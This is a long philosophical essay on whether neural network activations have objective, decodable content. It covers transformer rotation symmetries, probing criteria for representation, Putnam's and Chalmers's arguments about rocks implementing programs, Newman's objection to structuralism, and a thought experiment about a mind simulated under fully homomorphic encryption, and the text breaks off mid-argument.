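# Whether a neural network's activations can be objectively interpreted when their content seems structured from the inside

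## What it means for an activation to have content and for an outsider to read it

Brains and artificial neural networks both work by passing signals among large numbers of simple units. Each unit responds with some strength at each moment, and the list of those strengths is the network's activation. An activation's content is whatever it is about. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long asked what makes an activation about anything. They ask, for example, why one pattern of firing in a person's visual cortex is about a red cup and another is about a flight of stairs, or why one list of numbers inside a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) is about Paris. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside artificial networks, claim to find such content in activations. The value of those claims depends partly on whether activations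 have definite content.

To the owner of a perception this hardly looks like a question. Someone who sees a red cup to the left of a green one does not pick that scene out from several candidates. An observer who records the firing of the same person's neurons has only numbers, though, and must decide how to read them. As an argument, the puzzle runs:

1. Experienced content seems definite and organised. The cup looks red and looks to be on the left, and it does not look that way only under one reading among others.
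2. The activation that carries the experience is a list of numbers, and a list of numbers by itself fits many readings. The pair (3, 1) could record three parts red to one part green, a position on a map, or the third of January.
3. So either something besides the numbers fixes the content, or the content is not an objective fact about the network.

Anyone who holds that something else fixes the content needs to say what it is. Candidates include the connections through which the activation has its effects, its similarity to the network's other states, the history that shaped the network, and the world outside it. Anyone who gives up on objectivity can point to measuring instruments. A rock conveys information just as a thermometer does. Even if the thermometer, unlike the rock, has the function of representing temperature, *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) raises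 the question of whether it represents temperature in itself or only for someone. Perhaps an activation means red only for a scientist with the right chart. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that an observer can read any physical system as running any program. One can also doubt that experience is as definite as it seems.

### Weights, layers and features

An artificial network consists of layers of units. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activation by weights, which are connection strengths, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, a vast number of times for a large language model. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, while the activation changes with every input. Researchers can record all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain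 with a separate electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation.

Most language models are transformers. For each word, or piece of a word, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow) called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which multiplies the vector by one table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the result by a second table. After the last layer, another table of weights turns the vector into a score for every possible next word.

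A decoder is any rule or trained program that maps activations to a statement of their content. The simplest decoder uses the activation of a single unit, but single units often respond to several unrelated things. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) instead looked for directions in the space of activations, which are combinations of units in fixed proportions. The images that most strongly activated such a direction looked more alike than those that most strongly activated a single unit, both in an image-recognition network and, for the most part, in three sets of recordings from the visual systems of brains. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept or property. Klindt and colleagues define features in terms of what a human observer can discern, so their definition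 involves some human judgement.

### Different numbers, same computation

Suppose a layer has two units whose activation is (3, 1), and a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 2). That unit's input is the sum of each number times its weight: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If we draw (3, 1) as an arrow and rotate it a quarter turn anticlockwise, it becomes (−1, 3). The same rotation turns the weights into (−2, 1). The input is now (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 1, which is still 5, so the computation is the same even though the numbers have changed. This works for any angle and any number of units, because the sum depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, which stay the same when both arrows rotate together.

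Mixing the two versions can give a badly wrong result. Applying the turned weights to the original activation gives 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5. If 5 stood for "bright" and −5 for "dark", a decoder that suited one version would give the opposite of the correct reading for the other. The two versions share the relation between activation and weights, which an observer who has only the activation does not have.

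Ferrando and colleagues give the general form. If a network multiplies an input *x* by two tables of weights to get the output *xW*₁*W*₂, we can insert a rotation *O* and its inverse between them, giving *xW*₁*OO*⁻¹*W*₂. The output stays the same, but the activation in the middle changes from *xW*₁ to *xW*₁*O*.

This freedom applies to the linear parts of a network, which only multiply and add. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately removes most of it. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged, so the original network still gives 5, but it changes (−1, 3) to (0, 3), and the turned weights then give 3. Some changes still preserve the output. Swapping the two units along with their weights gives 5, from (1, 3) with (2, 1). Doubling the first unit and halving its weight also gives 5, from (6, 1) with (½, 2). *Polymorphism Is Rotation*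 (McCann, 2026) lists reordering units and rescaling each by a positive factor among the changes that preserve the function of a small ReLU transformer, together with a rotation of its residual stream.

The residual stream can be rotated because the layers connect to it through linear steps. A transformer does normalise the vector first, but in RMSNorm, one version of this step, the scaling depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. The proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that a rotation can pass through normalisation and attention, but that the unit-wise function allows only reordering. *ConQuR* (2026) adds that the same rotation must apply to the whole stream, since every layer adds to the same vector.

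Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied a random rotation into every weight matrix that connects to the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters. The rotation changed the model's prediction error, about 3.02 on their scale, by much less than the error varies between models trained from different random seeds. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to remove extreme values from a model's activations so that the model can run on four-bit numbers.

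Elhage and colleagues found those extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer, where chance would have spread them out. They suspected Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts each stored number on its own scale. The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the favoured coordinates disappear when a simpler algorithm replaces it. The favoured coordinates therefore result from how the model was trained. Rotating the finished model removes them without changing its predictions, so the coordinates are a poor candidate for what fixes content, at least if content has to do with what the model does. A direction identified by its role is a better candidate, because it rotates with the rest of the model. The analysis in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) starts from the direction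 of the model's own prediction, and in every model tested it revealed a clearer ordering in the activations than a control based on variance alone.

The rotation makes it hard to apply a reading of one network to another. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to split activations into features. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than guessing their average would. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations from both copies, it explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance. McCann, an independent researcher, tested only small models, so it is still unknown whether large ones differ only by a rotation.

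### Three questions inside "objectively interpretable"

Calling activations objectively interpretable may mean that their content is determinate, so there is a fact about what a state is about, whether or not anyone can discover it. It may instead mean that the content is recoverable, so an outsider could feasibly work it out from the physical state. Or it may mean that a proposed reading can be tested by intervention, that is, by changing the activation and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as the reading predicts.

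An activation can have content that an outsider cannot read. A letter in a script that nobody alive can read still has a definite meaning, though that meaning may never be recovered. An outsider who has the activation (−1, 3) but not the network's weights is in much the same position as someone holding that letter. A decoder gives some output for any numbers, however, so a fluent answer is weak evidence that the activation had content.

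Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for determinacy. They hold that a trained network has a real internal structure, and that a faithful explanation must match it step by step, not only in its final output. They are more cautious about whether humans can recover that structure. They call the claim that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn a "conjecture", and name it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever wants it. This is compatible with objectivity, just as two accurate maps of the same coast can differ in scale and in what they leave out.

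Intervention also has limits. Researchers can record activations while a model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another, and Quanta Magazine describes how they have located stored facts in this way. Yet even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, editing a different part sometimes changes what the model outputs about it. A successful edit shows that a state affects behaviour but does not rule out other interpretations of that state. Other components also sometimes compensate when researchers switch one off, so an edit may fail even if the state it targets normally affects behaviour.

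### When an activation counts as a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding (2023) turns three conditions for representation that philosophers widely accept into experiments. She divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier part turns an input into an activation and the later part turns that activation into an output. She studies the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs because, she observes, a single message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it.

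The pattern must first carry *information* about the property. For example, to check whether activations in BERT, an early language model, carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural, researchers train a probe, a small decoder, on activations labeled with the right answers, then try it on activations from new sentences. They want to know the mutual information *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), which is how much knowing the activation *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *Z*. The probe's error sets a lower bound on the mutual information, and the bound rises as the error falls.

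Carrying information is by itself a weak requirement. The most permissive concept of representation in *Use and usability* (2026) requires nothing else, so under that concept a person's heart rate represents how excited the person is. Tree rings, the example in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system to interpret it.

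The condition of *use* therefore requires the network to draw on the information to perform its task. For example, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" when filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us". If it does so by using the grammatical number of the nouns, then removing information about number from the activation should make the two forms roughly equally likely. But nobody knows how the later layers decode number, so Harding asks for an edit that makes every plausible probe less certain and leaves the other information in the activation unchanged. A plausible probe might be one that is linear and no larger than necessary. Leaving the other information unchanged is hard because the same activation carries information about many properties.

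Finally, *misrepresentation* must be possible. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher traces the error to an activation that marks "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun. This diagnosis makes sense only if an activation can be wrong. Information, as *Is there a future for AI without representation?* uses the term, cannot be wrong. People may misread a tree's age from its rings, but the error is theirs and not in the rings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a test in which researchers transplant information about a property into an activation that lacks it, then check whether the model treats the input as having that property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which part of a network encodes two different inputs as the same and the network then gives the wrong label.

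*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to this scheme. The first is that misrepresentation should not be a criterion, because it explains nothing on its own. The second, which is more serious for the puzzle about objectivity, is that Harding makes her account less general by tying representation to a particular task. She deliberately stipulates the task so that she doesn't have to settle whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. An activation that meets all her criteria has content relative to a task, and a defender of objective content must still explain why that task is the network's own rather than one people assigned to it. Harding points out that current models go through several stages of training with different objectives, which complicates an obvious answer, that the task is the training objective.

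### Experience and report

These criteria don't mention experience. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. When someone is burned, the way it hurts is phenomenal consciousness, while access consciousness lets them complain, look for cold water and keep away from the stove. Block's example of a possible gap between the two is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. The person may have heard the noise all along without having access to it, or may have had access to it and ignored it. It is not obvious what they could say to settle which of these happened.

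Access consciousness is defined by its function, so an outsider can investigate it with the methods already described, by finding the activation, editing it, and seeing whether the report changes. Such experiments don't directly test for phenomenal consciousness. The weights produce a report from activations, but the state that the report describes may not have helped produce it. People can sincerely give wrong reasons for their own choices. A language model's training text contains many descriptions of what it is like to see red, so the model could produce another whether or not it has any experience. The lack of a report doesn't show a lack of experience either, since an infant may feel pain and be unable to say so.

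The puzzle's opening premise does not carry over unchanged from people to machines. A person can support it by appealing to their own experience. With a language model, the evidence about how things appear "from the inside" consists of what the model reports and what it has available to report. If the model says that some content is definite, that statement is another output to explain. A sceptic can make the same argument about people. If the definiteness of experience is a judgement that people are disposed to make, then it belongs to access, and scientists must explain why brains produce that judgement. Brains might produce it even if the content were less definite than it seems.

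## A rock that can be described as running any program

An argument by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam threatens the whole idea of definite content. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti, 2017, *What is a physical realization*). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton describes a machine as a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Any program that uses limited memory can be described this way. If Putnam was right, a rock runs all of these programs, and an observer can pick whichever one they like.

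Suppose a rock lies in the morning sun and warms by a degree every minute. Call its complete physical states in four successive minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4. Now take an automaton with two states, A and B, where A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Over four steps it runs A, B, A, B. Define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4". The rock is then in A, B, A and B in turn, just as the plan requires. Other definitions give other programs:

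| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B |
| Three-state cycle | A | B | C | A |
| Listing the primes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The trick works only if the rock never returns to exactly the same state. If the rock were in s1 again at minute 2, s1 would have to count as both A and B. Putnam thought ordinary objects cannot repeat a state, because radiation from natural clocks reaches all of them and leaves them slightly different at every moment.

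Many readers object that a state defined as "s1 or s3" looks contrived. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996), the best-known reply to Putnam, does not rely on this objection. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of states that would support it. He also rejects the complaint that the definitions change with time, because the minutes only help us pick out the states, and "s1 or s3" is a fixed set of physical conditions.

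Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar result in less detail. He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movement in it had the same form as the program. He argued that a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, whereas a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall, but he thought this would not help, because an observer would still be assigning the symbols.

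The argument about the rock also applies to activations. Suppose a researcher records a language model's activations on four prompts about Paris and writes a table that pairs each activation with a position in a chess game. The table decodes all four activations without error. Another table could pair the same activations with the steps of a recipe. If the existence of such a table is enough to give an activation content, then every activation represents everything rather than anything specific.

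### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that a rule such as "A leads to B" implies that if the machine were in A, however it got there, it would go to B. The rock fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that a rock that warms up in the morning may not get any warmer when it is at the same temperature in the evening. Many automata also have states that a particular run never reaches, and Putnam's construction matches nothing in the rock to those states. It matches only what Chalmers calls a trace, the record of a single run.

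Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that steps through its states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a scratch on the surface. Consider an automaton in which A and B alternate and, separately, C and D alternate. When the dial is at 1, the clock's odd steps count as A and its even steps as B. When the dial is at 2, they count as C and D. Under this mapping, if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. Most physical objects contain something like a clock and a dial, so requiring the right counterfactual behaviour does not rule out the rock. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each starting state leads to only one sequence of states.

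Inputs allow the path to branch, but they do not remove the problem either. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If the first machine also has a dial and a recorder that keeps every input, each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. We can map that state to whatever state the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. By the definition so far, the first machine tests for primes. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but admits that he has to accept it.

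Chalmers excludes the rock by requiring each component of a computation to occupy its own region of the physical system. Each component has its own values, and the rules for how those values change must hold for every combination of them. An artificial network clearly meets these requirements. For example, a unit with weights (1, 2) receives 5 from the activation (3, 1), and it would have received 11 from (3, 4). A rock warming in the sun doesn't run the same network, because it has no separate region for each unit such that a change in one region alters the others by the right amounts.

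If every component keeps a record of the entire previous state, an observer can still map those records however they like, even under Chalmers's definition. But a system of three components would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers takes this growth to rule out any realistic case, though he regards even the logical possibility as a sign that his definition is imperfect. The definition may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves values from place to place instead of keeping each one in its own region.

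I think this reply succeeds against Putnam's rock, but it leaves some questions about content open. A network can still run several computations at once. Chalmers accepts this and allows that one piece of matter could have two minds. Shagrir argues in *Minds and Machines* that the available theories of implementation permit a system to run different complex automata simultaneously, and he takes such cases as evidence against the idea that running the right automaton is enough for a mind. A computation also doesn't determine what it is about. The same adding program can total apples or votes, so an observer who knows exactly what a network computes may still not know what its activations are about.

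Philosophers also dispute whether counterfactuals should matter at all. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, relies on a weaker result than Putnam's, that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton's run over a limited stretch of time. Even this causes trouble if experience depends only on what actually happens. Chalmers mentions an argument by Tim Maudlin (1989) for thinking that it does. Suppose someone blocks a connection in a part of the brain that is idle at the moment. The events in the brain stay the same, but some statements about what it would have done become false. It is hard to believe that this changes the person's experience. Similarly, a unit at zero in an artificial network passes nothing on, so deleting its outgoing weights doesn't change the current output. Chalmers answers that these counterfactuals are part of what makes something a computation,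 and leaves Maudlin's argument for separate treatment.

One could agree with Maudlin about idle connections and still deny that the rock runs the program, by requiring each state to actually cause the next. The sun causes the rock's changes of state, so s1 does not cause s2, whereas in a network the activation of one layer causes the activation of the next. This seems to me the better position for anyone who wants experience to depend on what is happening now, although it needs an account of causation that does not reintroduce the counterfactuals.

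### Limits on the decoder

In Putnam's construction, the observer does nearly all the computing, because someone must carry out the long calculation before writing a table that matches its steps to the rock's states. In a 1996 reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jack Copeland rejects such mappings because people construct them after the fact. A genuine mapping stays fixed while it predicts new states. Harding's probes have to pass a similar test on new sentences. The chess table would fail this test because it would have no entry for a fifth prompt.

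This suggests a limit on how complicated a decoder may be. For a pocket calculator, the rule "high voltage is 1, low voltage is 0" covers every sum, while the table for a million steps of a rock needs about a million entries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Millhouse proposed in 2019 that acceptable mappings should minimise the length of the shortest program that gets from the physical description to the computational one. Codebreaking gives this idea some support. A codebreaker who can choose a key as long as the message can turn a ciphertext into any message of that length, but when the key is short and the text is long, two keys rarely produce two sensible readings. Proofs that very flexible decoders can map networks to arbitrary algorithms are another reason for such a limit.

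The limit also has problems. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching between two languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a million steps but may determine which readings of a single activation the limit allows. Some bad readings are also simple. The rule "odd minutes are A, even minutes are B" is very short, yet it still lets the rock be described as running the alternating automaton. And an encrypted computation might have a good reading that nobody could find without the key. A limit on decoders is therefore better suited to the question of whether content is recoverable than to the question of whether it is determinate. If a cup looks red to someone, it is unclear why that should depend on how briefly an observer could describe their neurons.

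Anderson and Piccinini (2024) try to exclude the rock without measuring programs. Their "robust mapping account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, requires every physical state that counts as A to be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as A itself. The rock's mapping fails because someone who learns that the rock is in s1 knows that this is the first A and not the second, which they couldn't learn from "A" alone. Digital circuits pass because engineers design them so that small voltage differences have no effect later. I am less sure that trained networks pass, because two activations that both carry the information "plural" usually differ in many other ways that affect what the network does next. The account lets a computational state belong to one subsystem, which may help, but somebody would have to find that subsystem first. *A Perspective on Putnam's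 Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats the general problem as a practical one and looks for an algorithm that identifies which automata a given physical system "naturally" implements.

### Facts outside the network

Other philosophers look to a network's history, surroundings or function to explain what fixes its content. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and roughly 150,000 connections, but these don't explain it. The explanation, if there is one, seems to involve the training, in which programmers adjusted the network until its outputs matched the scores that human assessors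 had given in millions of old cases. Different training data could have turned the same initial network into a program for guessing people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever therefore defend externalism, the view that facts outside a system help determine what its states are about.

Lucie also points to one unit in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means. The bank replies that the number means nothing on its own. Externalism alone does not show that the bank is wrong, because the network was trained to produce credit scores, and that history bears most directly on the final number. An externalist still has to explain how that history could give meaning to the units in between.

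On one view, a state is about whatever reliably causes it or at least correlates with it. This would connect a pattern in the visual cortex with red things, but it leaves little room for error. If a green cup in odd light sometimes produces the pattern, the pattern might just mean "red, or green in odd light". Theories of function handle error better. If evolution or training shaped a state to respond to red things, the state is wrong when a green cup triggers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about computation. On a purely causal account, a broken calculator that gives the wrong sum has correctly computed a different mathematical function, but it has miscomputed if the account includes what the calculator is supposed to do. A rock cannot miscompute in this sense because it isn't supposed to do anything.

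Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that rocks are not computers because they lack semantic properties, such as being about something. That is a reasonable view of computation, but it can't defend content against Putnam's argument, because it assumes the point at issue, that some states are about things and others are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if anyone may freely interpret anything as a representation, a rock can again be described as running any program.

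These replies differ in what they say determines an activation's content, beyond the activation itself. Chalmers's reply also requires the network's connections and facts about what would happen under other activations. The connections are part of the present network, but history, environment and function may lie entirely outside it. Suppose two people are physically identical, but one grew up surrounded by water and the other by a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Externalists hold that matching states in their brains are about different substances, even though examining the brains alone could not reveal the difference.

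This may be acceptable for a word like "water", but it is harder to accept for experience. In a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has no past, so no evolution or learning has given its brain states a function. If function fixes all content, then at first nothing the duplicate sees looks like anything in particular. Those who believe that experience depends only on the present physical state must reject that conclusion, because the original person is in the same state and sees a red cup.

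People who think the present state determines how things seem can divide content in two. Philosophers call what a state refers to, which depends on the world, wide content, and how things seem, which depends only on what is inside the head, narrow content. But narrow content then needs a basis inside the head, which brings back the problem that a rock can be described as running any program. Since a rotation can change an activation without changing the computation, these people have good reason to count the network's connections as part of its present state.

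### Newman's objection

Another internal candidate is relational structure. Perhaps a state counts as an experience of orange because of its relations to other states, such as being more similar to red and yellow than to blue, so that no labels would be needed. The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for ideas of this kind sixty years before Putnam's book. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which claimed that we know only the structure of the unperceived world.

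Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, says that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that related members of one system always correspond to related members of the other. For example, a diagram in which dots stand for people and lines join acquaintances has the same structure as the group of people. He then observes that any collection of things can have any structure, provided it contains the right number of things.

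A dark drawer holds a cup, a coin and a key. Someone tells us that some relation orders them just as "brighter than" orders the sun, the moon and a star. In logic, a relation can be just a list of pairs, so we can supply one: (cup, coin), (coin, key) and (cup, key). This list has exactly the structure of "brighter than", and so do the lists for the five other possible orders. We have therefore learned only that the drawer holds three objects. If we were told instead that a light meter gives the cup a higher reading than the coin, we would learn more, because that claim could be false.

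Newman thinks that allowing only real relations, and excluding lists made up for the occasion, does not solve the problem. Once the objects have names, we can always find a relation that is real but trivial. "Comes earlier in the dictionary" puts the coin before the cup and the cup before the key, and nobody invented it for this drawer. Russell's defender would then have to exclude trivial relations and keep important ones. But Russell had said that we know only which things the relations in the unperceived world connect, so the defender has no grounds for calling one relation more important than another.

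Newman concluded that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as one event's being causally next to another. An opponent may then ask why we cannot know other things directly too. Readers usually take Russell's letter to Newman about the paper, dated 24 April 1928, as a concession. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2017) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text and that Russell's view of the challenge has been misunderstood as a result.

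Describing activations as having "the structure of colour experience" tells us almost nothing until we specify the relation that gives them this structure, because for any three activations, some relation places one between the other two. Researchers usually choose distance, which they can at least measure, but it is not obviously the right choice. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 2.8 apart, and with weights (1, 2) they give the next unit 5 and 7. Doubling the first unit's activation and halving its weight changes the activations to (6, 1) and (2, 3), which are about 4.5 apart, but the next unit still receives 5 and 7. The distance has changed although the network computes the same thing.

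A defender of structure therefore has to name a relation in advance, without choosing it to produce the wanted pattern, and give a reason to think that the system depends on it. One promising candidate is how states differ in their effects on later states. These differences survive the rescaling, and researchers can test them by changing an activation and watching what follows. Russell had no such test, because he was talking about events that nobody could observe. If the structure is meant to explain experience, the defender must also say why differences in effect should correspond to differences in how things look.

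## A mind computed under encryption

Even if the connections within a network determine what its activations are about, an outsider with a complete record of both may be unable to work it out. For example, cryptography has a method for running a program on data that stay unreadable throughout.

With ordinary encryption, the owner of a file has to decrypt it before doing anything with it. Fully homomorphic encryption removes this step. *Targeted Malleability* (2022) defines it as encryption that lets anyone compute any function on encrypted data. A hospital could send encrypted scans to another company's computer, which would run a diagnostic program on them and return an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital could read. Craig Gentry discovered the first such scheme in 2009.

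### Calculating with encrypted bits

A simple version of the method uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, we pick a small random number *r* and another random number *q* and calculate

*c* = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*.

To decrypt *c*, we divide it by *p* and keep the remainder. This removes *pq* and leaves *m* + 2*r*. We then divide by 2 and keep the remainder again, which leaves *m*. With *p* = 101, the bit 1 can become 712 or 508, and we can add or multiply these two numbers:

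| | Encrypted number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit 1, with *r* = 2 and *q* = 7 | 712 | 5 | 1 |
| The bit 1, with *r* = 1 and *q* = 5 | 508 | 3 | 1 |
| Their sum | 1220 | 8 | 0 |
| Their product | 361696 | 15 | 1 |

Adding the encrypted numbers gives the "exclusive or" of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying gives their "and", which is 1 when both are. These two operations and a constant 1 are enough to build a circuit for any program that runs for a limited time. Whoever does the adding and multiplying doesn't need to know the key, 101.

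The part of the remainder that comes from *r* is called noise, and it grows with every operation. For example, 712 × 712 × 712 should leave a remainder of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, but that is more than 101, so the division leaves 24, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1. LIMSWiki's *Homomorphic encryption* describes the same limit in the scheme that Gentry started from. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, to produce a new ciphertext (encrypted text) with less noise.

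The scheme needs noise, despite the trouble it causes, because without it an eavesdropper could easily find the key. For example, 0 might be encrypted as 707 or 505, and the largest number that divides both is the key, 101. Euclid's algorithm finds this divisor quickly even when the ciphertexts are enormous. With noise, the eavesdropper has only numbers close to multiples of the key. The toy version is still insecure, since anyone can try every odd number up to 101. Real schemes use numbers far too long for that, and they rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a feasible time. One is "learning with errors", which means finding a list of secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists fully homomorphic encryption among the things that a fast quantum algorithm for this problem would break.

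In *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, Aaronson mentions a 2002 result that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme that always encrypts the same data in the same way. The result doesn't apply to Gentry's scheme because its encryption is random, like that of the toy version, which can encrypt 1 as either 712 or 508.

The probes that interpretability researchers train on activations would fail here. Brakerski (2012) proved in *When Homomorphism Becomes a Liability* that if an encryption scheme can compute a majority vote on encrypted bits, no program can learn its decryption rule from examples, even approximately. The decryption rule therefore cannot be linear.

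The right key still differs from most wrong ones, which give inconsistent results over a long calculation. Suppose a snooper guesses that the key is 103. Dividing 712 and 508 by 103 leaves 94 and 96, so both would decrypt to 0, and their sum, 1220, should too. But dividing 1220 by 103 leaves 87, which decrypts to 1. Someone with unlimited time could therefore try every key and find one that fits, but for a real scheme this would take longer than anyone has.

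### The lost key

In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson described a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it on a computer without decrypting it, and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. The question is whether it is producing your consciousness.

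The encryption hides the data but not necessarily the program. Someone watching the toy version can see which numbers the machine adds and multiplies, so they can draw the circuit and might recognise it as a brain simulator. They would lose this clue too if the program were itself part of the encrypted data. Even with the clue, they could not tell what the brain was thinking. They also could not tell when it had the same thought twice, because the same bits look different each time. They could intervene by adding 508 to 712, which changes a 1 into a 0, but without the key they would not know the bit's value before or after, and all of its later effects would be encrypted as well.

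*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a message to an online discussion list, presents the case as a dilemma. If the simulation is conscious, it is hard to see how it can access its own mental states without the key. If it is not conscious, it is a philosophical zombie, which functions like a conscious being but has no experience, at least until someone decrypts it.

The first half of this dilemma is less serious than it looks, because the simulated brain never has to read the ciphertext. When it checks one of its own states, the machine does more additions and multiplications. The result is an encrypted "yes", which affects later steps exactly as an ordinary "yes" would. A commenter in the discussion of *celene's thoughts on consciousness* makes a similar point, that language models receive their input as voltages in a chip but don't need any sense of the voltages.

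### Taylor's argument

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (October 2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argues that such a simulation probably can be conscious. She focuses mainly on beliefs, such as the belief that there is a wall behind you, and sets aside what colours are like. She assumes that each complete physical state of the universe corresponds to exactly one mental state, which she writes as a function *h* from physical states *P* to mental states *M*. She does not assume that anyone could calculate *h* in a reasonable time.

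Her argument then runs as follows:

1. A digital computer running the right program can be conscious. Taylor relies partly on an argument by Chalmers, in which engineers gradually turn a brain into a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation is not conscious, experience must either fade or suddenly stop along the way, while the person behaves as if nothing has happened. Both seem implausible.
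2. Fully homomorphic encryption can be secure against every computer that physics allows.
3. Encrypting a conscious program makes no difference if the key is nearby. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers so that it can have their work without their experiencing it, then decrypts the results. Those results might include papers about consciousness. Taylor thinks it would be dubious to say that nobody had been conscious while writing them.
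4. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference either, and neither does repeating this until the key is a light year away.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference, because what somebody experiences here should not depend directly on an event a light year away.

If all this is right, the encrypted person knows what they believe, but someone who knew the whole present physical state of the universe could not work out those beliefs with any feasible computer. Taylor describes this by saying that "mind exceeds physics, epistemically".

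The argument depends mostly on the third step. If the simulation is conscious with the key in the next room, it is hard to see how the key's location could matter. In an earlier thread about Aaronson's talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a commenter says that losing the key removes the proof that the simulation is conscious but doesn't affect the consciousness itself. One possible objection to the third step is that the decryption produces the mind. The commenters on *celene's thoughts on consciousness* disagree about this. One argues that a "decryption" can do any share of the computation, up to computing the whole mind from an arbitrary string. That is true in general, and the argument that a rock runs every program relies on it. Another replies that, where a wrong key is detectable, decryption could consist of guessing keys and checking them, which needs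 little memory and doesn't look like thinking. In the toy scheme, the machine does the rest of the computation, and decrypting a bit takes only two divisions, whatever the brain is thinking.

Taylor then asks how the encrypted person's beliefs can be real. She distinguishes physics from reality, by which she means whatever ultimately exists, and sees three possibilities.

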